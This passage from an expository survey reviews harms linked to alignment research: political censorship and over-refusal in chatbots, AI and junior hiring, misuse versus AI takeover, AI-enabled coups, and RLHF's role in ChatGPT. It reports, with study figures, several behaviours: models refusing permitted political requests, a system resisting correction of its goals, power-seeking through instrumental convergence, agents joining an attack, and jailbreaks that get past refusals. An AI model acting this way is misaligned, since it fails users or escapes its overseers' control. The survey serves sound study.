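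Independent tests confirm that Chinese models refuse far more political questions than other models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models from 2023 and 2025 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

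Some Chinese models also gave false answers. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

Regulation is the most likely explanation for the gap between Chinese and foreign models, though Pan and Xu say they haven't proved it. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general lack of skill can't account for it. ChatGLM refused least among the Chinese models, and it was the only one of them that the researchers tested in a version from before the 2023 rules. But its academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

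The measured refusal rate depends heavily on what researchers count as a refusal. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek's R1 model to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. It returned an error or a blank reply for only 12 (1.9%). For another 72 (11%), R1 mentioned the subject in its written reasoning but left every keyword out of its final answer. If a model politely says it can't help, Pan and Xu would count that as a refusal, while Qiu and colleagues would probably count it as an evasive answer. The keyword test is also rough, because a model can discuss a protest without repeating its name.

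It is harder to tell which stage of development produces the censorship. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a general model used in R1's training, gave slanted stock answers to 13% of 10,030 prompts that R1 censors and refused 0.5%. These low rates suggest that R1's later training added much of the censorship. But the researchers picked the prompts because R1 censored them, so R1 was bound to show more censorship than V3.

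Chatbots outside China also censor political topics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports very high refusal rates for the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT on questions in Russian about political figures. It also notes that some refusals occur only because the model doesn't recognise the person.

### What censors could do already

Governments censored what people read before language models existed. The Chinese government had long made internet companies remove forbidden material, and Google and other American companies once agreed to censor their products to get into the Chinese market. When ChatGPT appeared, China blocked it. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that a ban works without any alignment research.

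A state can even slant models it does not control. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, closely matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

They then trained an open-weight Llama 2 model to predict the text of such news, without rewarding it for any opinion. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original did almost 80% of the time. Commercial models show a similar pattern. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that answers about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable in Chinese than in English 84% of the time for GPT-4o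 and 88% for Claude Opus. Some of that difference may come from ordinary Chinese writers who like their country. Still, the Llama experiment shows that state media can slant a model through text prediction alone, so this harm would exist without alignment work. Alignment work might reduce it by training models to give the same answer in every language.

Refusal training may also create censorship that no government asked for. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*, a study by Meta's independent review body, the Oversight Board, tested ten commercial models by requesting flyers and poems criticising political leaders. Researchers ran the tests from Australia, where such criticism is legal. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% about freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote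 all five about Donald Trump, according to Osmonbekov.

The test used few prompts, and the Oversight Board couldn't tell whether training data, refusal training or a deliberate rule caused the refusals. But two capable models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of these requests, so refusals don't automatically come with greater ability. If over-cautious refusal training caused them, alignment work created this harm. Grok's lack of refusals doesn't show that it is politically neutral, because a model can answer every question and still favour its owner's politics.

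The harm a censored chatbot adds depends on what its users would otherwise read. Someone in Beijing who asks DeepSeek about Tiananmen Square would probably have used a censored search engine instead, so the chatbot may add little. A student in Tokyo could have used an uncensored search engine, so a chatbot that omits the massacre leaves her worse informed than a search would have. The added harm per user may therefore be greatest outside the country that imposed the censorship.

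### What better alignment methods add

Better alignment methods make censorship more precise, so a censor can block forbidden subjects while annoying fewer innocent users. In an invented example, people ask a chatbot 10,000 questions, 100 of them on forbidden subjects. A crude keyword filter stops 80 of these but also blocks 10% of the harmless questions, or 990. A well-trained model stops 95 and blocks only 1% of the harmless ones, or 99. The filter therefore blocks about 12 harmless questions for each forbidden one it stops, while the trained model blocks about one. Only the trained model would meet the standard's reported limits. The safe-completion method that OpenAI used for GPT-5 could help a censor in the same way, because it teaches a model to give a useful answer that omits the unwanted part.

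Censorship of this kind is also harder to see than a blocked web page, because a smooth answer that changes the subject doesn't show that anything is missing. Qiu and colleagues detected it in R1 only because they could read the model's reasoning, which a company can hide. In tests of a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that the reasoning broke off almost immediately in 96% of refusals. Auditors can also look for such a pattern, but developers can probably train it away.

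Censorship in a model's parameters can also persist after another company retrains the model. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, tested models that Japanese companies had made by retraining Chinese ones. Some still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards. This is a little surprising, because O'Brien and colleagues found that training on unrelated text quickly wore away safeguards against biological misuse. The Chinese models may have learned some of their positions from their initial training data, and a later owner would find these harder to change than a tendency to refuse.

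Newer methods also reduce the labour needed to change a model's politics. With RLHF, a company has to collect new ratings and train a new reward model. Other methods, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, have the model judge and revise its own answers against written principles, so a censor can rewrite the principles when the party line changes and let the model generate the new training data. In 2024, China's regulator announced plans for a chatbot that follows political guidelines, including Xi Jinping's political philosophy.

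Alignment research therefore probably has a small effect on whether an authoritarian state censors chatbots and a larger one on how well the censorship works. No one has measured the second effect. The studies of Chinese models show how much the models suppress, but they don't compare what users learn from a chatbot that relies on modern alignment methods with what users learn from one that has only keyword filters.

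### Proposed remedies

Ball and Hackemann want companies to show independent auditors their alignment policies, methods and data. They also call for standard tests of censorship and political bias that work without the company's cooperation. These tests are more useful than audits against a hostile government, which won't open its records but can't easily stop foreigners from questioning a public chatbot. Pan and Xu's study already works this way. A standard test would need to check for omissions and falsehoods as well as refusals. It would also need fresh questions, because a developer could train a model to pass a fixed set.

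The Oversight Board asks companies to publish government demands that affect their models and to tell users when a law or a company policy has shaped an answer. A label added by the company would be better than the model's own explanation, because models in the Board's test cited general rules against criticising leaders but applied them only to some leaders.

Another proposal is to keep many competing models available, so that no company or country decides what everyone reads. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) give some support for this in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. They compared how 19 models described 3,991 political figures and found differences between regions and among American models. A user who consults several models can notice that they disagree, but this doesn't help people whose government blocks foreign models.

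Ball and Hackemann also want schools to teach people how to spot manipulation, and researchers to write more honestly about how others might misuse their work. The conference that published their paper lets authors cover the subject in one stock sentence. Teaching may help less than they hope, because people in the experiments with expert persuaders could barely tell when their partner was making inaccurate claims.

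They don't want alignment research to stop. They argue that safeguards prevent serious harm today, such as chatbots helping criminals or encouraging suicide, and that reliable alignment becomes critical as AI systems act with less supervision. They don't mention another, practical reason to continue. Chinese companies already have methods that satisfy their regulator, so a halt would leave censors with working tools while everyone else lost the benefits of better ones.

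The conflict is sharpest over jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Ball and Hackemann describe the view that jailbreaks are a kind of insurance for freedom, as VPNs are for people behind a national firewall. A technique that makes refusals impossible to bypass would keep a would-be poisoner from getting instructions, but a censor could also use it to keep a dissident from getting an honest answer about Tiananmen Square.

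## Job losses and concentrated power

Chatbots that reliably do what their owners want benefit censors, employers who would rather not hire, and leaders who would rather not share power. Economists have detailed payroll data on AI and jobs but disagree about what caused the changes it shows. The case that aligned AI will concentrate power rests almost entirely on argument, because it mostly concerns systems more capable than today's.

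### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP for a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could take over their tasks, and tracked employment by age at each level of exposure.

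Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations. In the other three-fifths it grew by about 10%. The study's headline figure compares the two:

$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment elsewhere. The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from 19% of them losing their jobs, and separations (people leaving or losing jobs) became less common. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it is still growing. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

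These records show no sign of mass unemployment. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Base pay followed much the same trend in exposed jobs as in others.

The best evidence that AI is responsible comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on conversations with Claude, sorted by whether the model does a task for the user (automation) or helps the user do it (augmentation). Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation in an occupation, while augmentation made no clear difference. A general slowdown in office work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. But the data cover only one company's users, and Claude did the sorting.

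The study's headline result weakened when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation: the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 points to 9. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt graduates' prospects. Or AI may be hurting graduates in particular, because language models are best at the kind of knowledge that schools teach. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

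The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 2.2 points in a large government survey, which is within the margin of error, compared with 13.2 points in ADP's records over a similar period. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. The gap among ADP's employers is well established, but its national size and its cause are not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

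### The case for remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, the economists Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work explains more of the fall in junior hiring. Hiring a beginner is partly an investment, because the beginner takes up senior colleagues' time now and becomes an experienced worker later. Remote work makes beginners harder to supervise and can slow their learning, so the investment pays less.

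The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate because the same occupations are exposed to both. Software developers rank near the top for both and electricians near the bottom, and the correlation between the two rankings is 0.77. In a study that looks only at exposure to AI, the effect of remote work could therefore look like an effect of AI.

Lambert and Schindler studied records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they analyzed exposure to AI and to remote work separately, a large increase in either (two standard deviations) predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were juniors. When they analyzed the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often couldn't be told apart from zero. They found effects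 of a similar size when they measured which firms and regions had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a different result with their own data, where allowing for remote work reduced the gap only from 18 points to 15. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and found that exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The disagreement may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler took hiring records from online career profiles and judged who was junior by position and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records and judged by age.

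The timing of the fall in junior hiring seems to favour remote work as the cause. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues see the early part of the fall as the end of a pandemic boom. Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI rose 13 points, relative to other jobs, between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020. It has since fallen 30 points, to 17 points below its 2018–19 level. If the fall were only the end of the boom, it should have stopped in late 2022.

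That is a good reply to the claim that nothing new happened after 2022, but it is a weaker reply to Lambert and Schindler, because remote work also continued after 2022 and firms may have taken years to learn how hard it is to train beginners at a distance. The two causes may also work together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work broke junior jobs into separate, routine tasks that software could then take over.

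Unemployment figures offer little evidence that AI is shutting graduates out of work altogether. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent US graduates. A New York Fed analysis, described by OPB, linked rising unemployment among young graduates to remote work and found that AI didn't explain it. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

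These findings are compatible with a 19% gap. The most exposed two-fifths of occupations employed about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, so the change in the age group's total employment was roughly

$$0.57 \times (-11\%) + 0.43 \times 10\% \approx -2\%$$

Growth in other jobs made up for most of the loss. Someone who would have become a junior programmer may be working in a warehouse instead, which doesn't raise the unemployment rate. The change might show up in pay, but a study by the economist Joshua Mask, reported by Temple University (2026), found lower earnings among new workers in jobs suited to remote work and no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI.

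Evidence appears sooner in freelance work, because clients can stop commissioning it at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. It also cites other research showing that demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%. So AI has probably taken some work from some people, but it is still unclear how much of the fall in junior hiring it explains.

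### Why employers want obedient systems

Alignment in the narrow sense, getting a system to do what its designers and users want, doesn't protect anyone's job. If a firm buys an AI system to do the work of three junior analysts and it does that work, the system has worked as intended. The analysts the firm never hires are harmed, though they neither designed nor used the system. A developer could train a model to coach beginners instead of doing their work, but employers would still decide which kind to buy.

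Better alignment may speed up the loss, because an employer has to trust a system before handing work to it. Leaving aside the junior's own mistakes, a firm saves money by using AI instead of a junior if

$$w > c + m + qL$$

where $w$ is the junior's monthly wage, $c$ is the price of the system, $m$ is the cost of checking its work, $q$ is the chance each month that it does something damaging that nobody asked for, and $L$ is the cost of the damage. Suppose the wage is $4,000, the system costs $200, checking costs $1,500 and the damage would cost $30,000. If $q$ is 10%, the system costs $4,700 a month in all and the firm hires the junior. If better alignment cuts $q$ to 2%, the cost falls to $2,300 and the firm doesn't hire.

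Capability progress also changes this calculation, since a more skilful system makes fewer mistakes. This makes it hard to say how much of any job loss comes from alignment. An employer has little use for a base model that can write a good report but might switch to an advertisement partway through, or for a model that follows instructions but can't write.

Rost and Stephany come closest to studying the employer's decision directly. They asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for more staff. They randomly told some managers that the work was standardised and others that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers who read about the complex work were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. They also rated human oversight as slightly more important, by 0.15 points.

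This fits the idea that employers delegate tasks they can specify and check. But the answers are stated intentions about an imaginary case. The experiment also varied the task but not the AI system, so it can't show whether managers would hire fewer people if the system followed instructions more reliably.

None of these employment studies measures whether alignment hastens job losses. The payroll and hiring studies compare occupations, but workers in all of them had access to much the same chatbots, which developers had already trained to follow instructions. A direct test would give similar firms systems that were equally capable but differed in how reliably they followed instructions, then compare how much work each firm handed over and how many people it hired. Until someone publishes such a test, the claim rests on a plausible argument about incentives.

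### Friederich on who controls AGI

Employers who need fewer workers have less reason to care what workers want. Simon Friederich's *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* (2023) raises an extreme version of this kind of worry about AGI. His central claim, quoted by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, is that fully aligned AGI "tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is." He argues that if AGI can outperform people at almost everything, a group with a monopoly or near-monopoly on it could have far more power than any present technology gives anyone.

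The danger depends heavily on one group having a monopoly, because rivals with equally capable systems can resist each other. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, which suggests that nobody has a long lead at the moment. But a short lead may be enough if the leader can use it to stop others from catching up. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that wide access is also dangerous, because if many people have AGI, any one of them could try to use it to subjugate the rest.

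### Two catastrophes

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung develop Friederich's point by comparing two possible catastrophes. In a takeover catastrophe, people build AGI with goals they didn't intend, and it disempowers them. In a misuse catastrophe, AGI does what its users intend, and they use it to dominate everyone else. If misaligned AGI leads to takeover and aligned AGI leads to misuse, humanity seems to face a dilemma.

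The argument that AI might try to take over relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal. A system would then have a reason to seek power whether it wanted to cure diseases or count grains of sand. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objected in 2024 that a system might gain little from extreme power compared with a moderate amount, and that trying to disempower humanity has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that this depends on the goal. "Have fun tonight" requires few resources, but more resources always help with a goal that has no limit in time or space, such as maximising pleasure. They expect companies to build systems with open-ended goals because such systems are more useful, but this is a business forecast they can't prove.

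Another objection is that AGI may have no single goal to maximise. Training might instead give it a collection of habits that different situations trigger, which seems to be how much of human behaviour works. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that planning is such a flexible way to solve problems that anything worth calling AGI would be able to do it, and that a planning system would notice that power is useful. Even habits could include seeking power if that had worked during training.

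On misuse, they add detail to Friederich's claim. They call the people whose goals a system serves its alignment target. The system gives no weight to the interests of anyone outside the target, so those people have no protection. With a weaker technology that would be ordinary unfairness, but with AGI it could mean subjugation.

### Why it is a tradeoff

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the dilemma is strict, partly because the target could include everyone whose interests matter morally. Nobody would then be outside it, so Friederich's argument from the definition of alignment would fail.

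Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough to carry out a dictator's long-term plan. A partially aligned system could just as well pose both dangers, following a terrorist's instructions once with disastrous results and still being liable to turn against everyone later.

They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. With static alignment, a system's goals match its target's goals now but don't change when the target's goals do. With dynamic alignment, they keep matching. Suppose a government trains a system to keep the electricity grid running and defend it from attack. A later president wants it to cut off cities that vote against him. A dynamically aligned system would cut them off, while a statically aligned one would keep supplying them with power. But if the country has a good reason to change the system's goals,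 the statically aligned system may resist that too, and the risk of takeover returns.

Alignment research could in principle reduce the risk of takeover without increasing the risk of misuse. Whether it does depends on which techniques researchers develop.

### Techniques that can serve bad aims

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine two groups of techniques, learning from feedback and representation engineering. Learning from feedback includes RLHF, simpler methods that train directly on people's preferences without a reward model, and Constitutional AI. In representation engineering, researchers find the pattern of internal network activity that goes with a trait such as honesty, then insert it while the model runs to make the model more honest. The same method can make the model less honest or more inclined to seek power.

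They think both groups increase the risk of misuse for much the same reason: the techniques give fine control over behaviour and work for any goal. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" (2022) acknowledges that its methods make it "easier to train pernicious systems." How much a technique adds to the risk depends on who can apply it.

| Way to change a model's behaviour | Access it takes | Who has that access |
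|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | Sending messages to the model | Any user |
| Learning from feedback | Further training of the model | The developer, some customers, and anyone with an open-weight model |
| Representation engineering | The model's internal activity | The developer and anyone with an open-weight model |

A jailbreak takes advantage of a model's training for helpfulness and honesty. That training makes the model willing and able to give true, useful answers, and the jailbreak gets past the harmlessness training that should have held back the dangerous ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suspect that a model with little helpfulness training would be less dangerous even if nobody had trained it to refuse.

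Designers have more power than users because they can retrain the system, and a government or employer may force even decent designers to do so. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recognise that a broad alignment target gives little protection against this. Even if a company aligned its system with the interests of all humanity, anyone who controls the parameters could start retraining it the next day to serve a general.

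Corrigibility, a common aim of safety research, means that a system lets people correct it. This protects them if its goals turn out to be wrong, but it also lets whoever is in charge give it worse goals. Greater independence could help a very capable agent resist misuse, but it makes a system more dangerous if its goals are wrong.

This argument is based on how the techniques work and on companies' failure to prevent misuse of present models, not on measurements of the effect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative" and acknowledge that they cover only a few techniques from a young field.

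### Kinds of alignment that may avoid the tradeoff

Their main candidate is robustness research, which could keep a system's behaviour stable under hostile inputs such as jailbreaks without giving anyone a new way to steer it. But it protects against misuse by users much better than misuse by owners. A perfectly robust system would ignore a terrorist's jailbreak but still serve the dictator who trained it. It would also be hard to correct if its original goals were wrong.

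They also suggest AI control, a set of methods for limiting the harm a system can do even if it is trying to cause harm. These methods could use information about who is using which system and for what. Closed-ended goals might also help, because a system that must finish one task by Friday would gain little from unlimited power.

They also suggest building systems that follow habits and never plan, but this doesn't fit well with the rest of the paper. They define AGI as able to plan, and they argue earlier that a system running on habits might still seek power. At best, the suggestion applies to systems weaker than the ones they worry about.

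These proposals all try to prevent the worst outcomes without perfecting anyone's control over the details. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this "worst-case AI safety". It could be hard to fund, because customers want detailed control.

### Replacing people who could refuse

A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to process orders and engineers to shut down the opposition's phones. Any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson and co-authors, describes how obedient AI systems could remove this check by replacing these people.

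A simple calculation shows how much the check could matter. Suppose a president orders the army to close parliament and needs 20 commanders to cooperate. Each has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others, and one refusal is enough to stop the plan. The chance that all 20 obey is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of the commanders, only five people can still refuse, and the chance of success rises to $0.9^5$, or about 59%. These numbers are invented, and real refusals aren't independent, since one officer's refusal may encourage others. But the example only requires systems that can do the particular jobs a coup depends on, even if they fall short of AGI.

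Alignment could create or prevent this harm, depending on whose wishes the systems follow. Fifteen copies of one model have had the same training, so they will tend to all obey or all refuse. If the model had a 90% chance of refusing to help close parliament, the plan's chance of success would fall to about 6%, half of what it was with only human commanders. A single training decision could protect parliament more than 15 officers who might each refuse on grounds of conscience, or it could remove all 15 of those checks at once.

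The limited evidence about present systems isn't reassuring. Only a few of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that governments may prefer systems that don't refuse. Neither case involved a coup, so the mechanism remains theoretical.

### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's summary of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), competition and failures to coordinate lead people to hand over control little by little, until institutions no longer respond to human feedback.

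Job losses and concentrated power can occur even if every AI system involved is aligned in the narrow sense of doing what its owner asks. A newspaper might replace its reporters with AI because its rivals have done so, a bank might let AI decide on loans because that is cheaper, and a ministry might use AI to answer citizens' letters. The reporters could then no longer threaten to strike, the loan officers could no longer bend a bad rule, and nobody at the ministry would read the letters. An owner who disliked the result couldn't easily go back to employing people, because competitors would still have lower costs.

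More reliable systems would probably speed this up, for the same reason that they make junior staff easier to replace. Better alignment of each system wouldn't stop it, since the systems are already following instructions. Stopping it would require an agreement or rule that binds competitors.

The employment data are only a weak test of this story. A fall in junior hiring fits its early stages, but total employment in the ADP sample has kept rising, and payroll records don't measure whether institutions still respond to people. A better test would track over time how often a human can overrule an automated decision about a loan or benefit.

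### Aligning systems with more than their owner

One reply to Friederich is that developers can align systems with the law, or with many parties, instead of with a single owner, so alignment does not by definition serve whoever is in charge. A model that refused every illegal order would be useless to a president attempting a coup.

A leader could still get around an AI system trained to refuse illegal orders. If he controls the legislature, he can make his orders legal first. If he doesn't, he can lie to the system about what is happening, as the hackers lied to Claude. A leader who controls the system's parameters can also order engineers to train the refusals away, but the engineers could refuse, so the original training would at least make him depend on some people's cooperation.

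A system aligned with many parties needs a rule for what to do when they disagree, such as when half the public wants a tax and half doesn't. Whoever writes that rule has some of the power that the arrangement was meant to share out. Democracies have the same problem with constitutions, which they handle by publishing the text and letting courts and voters argue about it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want companies to document how their training balances their own interests with those of users and outsiders, which would let the public have a similar argument about AI.

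A further reply is that a misaligned system of equal power is no safer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask readers to imagine that superintelligent aliens with unpredictable goals are on their way to Earth. The aliens might be friendly, but nobody would feel safe. A system with unknown goals offers none of the hopes that people have under a human ruler, whom they can bargain with or outlive, and whose system might leave them alone after his death.

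This reply is convincing if the powerful system will be built anyway. In that case, leaving AGI misaligned on purpose would be a terrible defence against dictators. The reply is less convincing under the slower-progress baseline, where people who couldn't control such a system might not build it, or might not put it in charge of an army. Nobody knows how many would hold back, but OpenAI's experience with its research model suggests that companies keep running systems they don't fully control.

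Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't recommend giving up on alignment, but they put more hope in measures that reduce both risks, such as slowing races between companies or countries, requiring outside tests before release, making developers liable for harm, and having firms that sell computing power check who their customers are. These measures make careless development less likely without helping anyone steer a system more precisely. Publishing a powerful model's parameters is harder to judge. It lets more people misuse the model and makes the model harder to keep aligned, but it also lets independent researchers study the model and leaves less power with the company that built it.

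## Human feedback training and the launch of ChatGPT

Alignment work can speed up AI development because it makes systems more useful, and useful systems attract customers and investment. Faster development would bring forward AI's effects on jobs, elections and computer security, so alignment work could hasten harms it doesn't otherwise affect, as well as benefits. People have argued most about RLHF, which alignment researchers helped develop and OpenAI then used to train ChatGPT.

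### From backflips to ChatGPT

If a designer can't write a good reward formula for a goal, the agent may learn the wrong behavior, like the one that flipped Lego bricks over instead of stacking them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) got around this by using human judgments. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and a simulated robot or game-playing program then trained to score highly on that model. The reward model used essentially the same formula as InstructGPT's.

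The method needed little human time. People judged less than 1% of what the program did and took about three to five seconds to compare each pair. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, although the researchers had no clear idea how to write a reward formula for one.

The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, presented the method as a step towards AI systems that pursue their designers' real goals. Christiano also wanted to use it on language models, but a 2017 prototype with an older type of network gave poor results. OpenAI had it working on language models by 2019 and used it to train a model to summarise text in 2020. With InstructGPT, OpenAI extended the method to almost anything a customer might type.

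Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Many of the test prompts came from people already using early InstructGPT models, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers at the time, spending on alignment was more cost-effective than spending on larger models, because the fine-tuning had needed so little computing.

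OpenAI's researchers also wanted to keep the "alignment tax" low, their term for the performance a model loses on other tasks when developers align it. A high tax would give companies a reason to use unaligned models, so keeping it low makes sense as a safety strategy. But InstructGPT also made a commercial case for alignment, because a cheap method that customers like helps companies sell AI.

ChatGPT was a small technical step from InstructGPT. OpenAI's Liam Fedus says in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that the company started from the same language model, added some conversations to the training data and adjusted the training a little. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview". According to a press account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first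 week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates of 100 million users in January 2023.

The bets are weak evidence about what caused the success, since only some employees of the company that made the models took part. Still, those employees underestimated demand at least tenfold, which fits the idea that the public was reacting to several years of progress it hadn't noticed, and not only to the latest change in training.

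### Christiano and Habryka

In early 2023, Christiano, who had left OpenAI two years before, defended his work on RLHF online. He argued that researchers can't test more ambitious ways of supervising AI until a basic one works, and that his RLHF work had done little to speed up AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs one of the main web forums on AI risk, disagreed that the effect on speed was small. He estimated that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and attributed most of that to RLHF.

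Habryka's $10 billion refers to extra spending across the whole industry, much of it inside Google, and not to Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, which happened to be for the same amount. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200–500 billion, that it could easily swing by half from year to year, and that about half of this swing depended on how well products did. The part that depended on products would then be $50–125 billion, and $10 billion is 8–20% of that. He thought this was a reasonable share for what seemed to be the fastest-growing consumer application ever.

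Every step in this calculation is a guess, but once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was willing to accept an increase of 2–5%. Their main disagreement was about how much time had been lost as a result and how much of it to blame on RLHF.

| | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
| RLHF's part in ChatGPT's effect | At least half | Small, because supervised training would have done nearly as well |

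Habryka's estimate in weeks is higher partly because he thought ChatGPT had attracted money aimed directly at AGI, which he guessed speeds up AGI three to five times as much as ordinary AI spending does. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a race between companies much worse. He particularly worried about Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the existing AGI companies and more able to resist regulation. Another participant replied that large companies often welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and that sudden advances might make the public want regulation.

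Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days, compared with 1–4 weeks for OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT. He estimated that his work had sped up progress by well under 1% while he was there. An increase of 0.3% over four years, for example, comes to about four days.

Whether a few weeks matter depends on what people would do with them. Suppose that each extra year of preparation lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point (an invented figure). Losing four weeks would then raise the chance by about 0.08 points, and losing 16 weeks by about 0.3. These increases are small, but a catastrophe would do so much harm that even Christiano's lower estimate isn't negligible.

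Christiano also thought that some of the lost time would have been lost anyway. If nobody had made language models easy to use, the public would have kept underestimating them, and investment would have grown faster once people noticed. He would rather have the surprise early, while the systems are still weak, and he expects most useful safety research to happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. One reader replied that people could decide not to rush when the surprise came. The reader has a point, but companies would have to agree to hold back, and a single company that refused could make up the delayed progress.

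### Whether supervised training would have been enough

How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. OpenAI would probably have used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, rather than release a raw text predictor to the public. Christiano thought a supervised model trained on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

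His main evidence came from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which was trained with supervised methods, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. In the comparisons he had seen, text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. He gave more weight to how OpenAI presented ChatGPT, which talked directly to ordinary users, while earlier models had mainly served developers.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Others in the discussion noted that text-davinci-002 had already benefited from human feedback, because it had learned to imitate whichever of its own answers reviewers rated highest. OpenAI may also have used different data for the two models. One participant had tried making text-davinci-002 hold a conversation and thought ChatGPT was far better on its first day. But ChatGPT was trained on conversations as well as with RLHF, so that impression doesn't show which helped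 more.

Ouyang and colleagues ran a more controlled test by comparing the largest InstructGPT model with a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate the contractors' answers. Raters preferred the InstructGPT model about 73% of the time. They preferred it to GPT-3 85% of the time, so supervised training had already produced part of the improvement. However, the supervised model had only about 13,000 training prompts, and a company that relied on this method would presumably have collected more.

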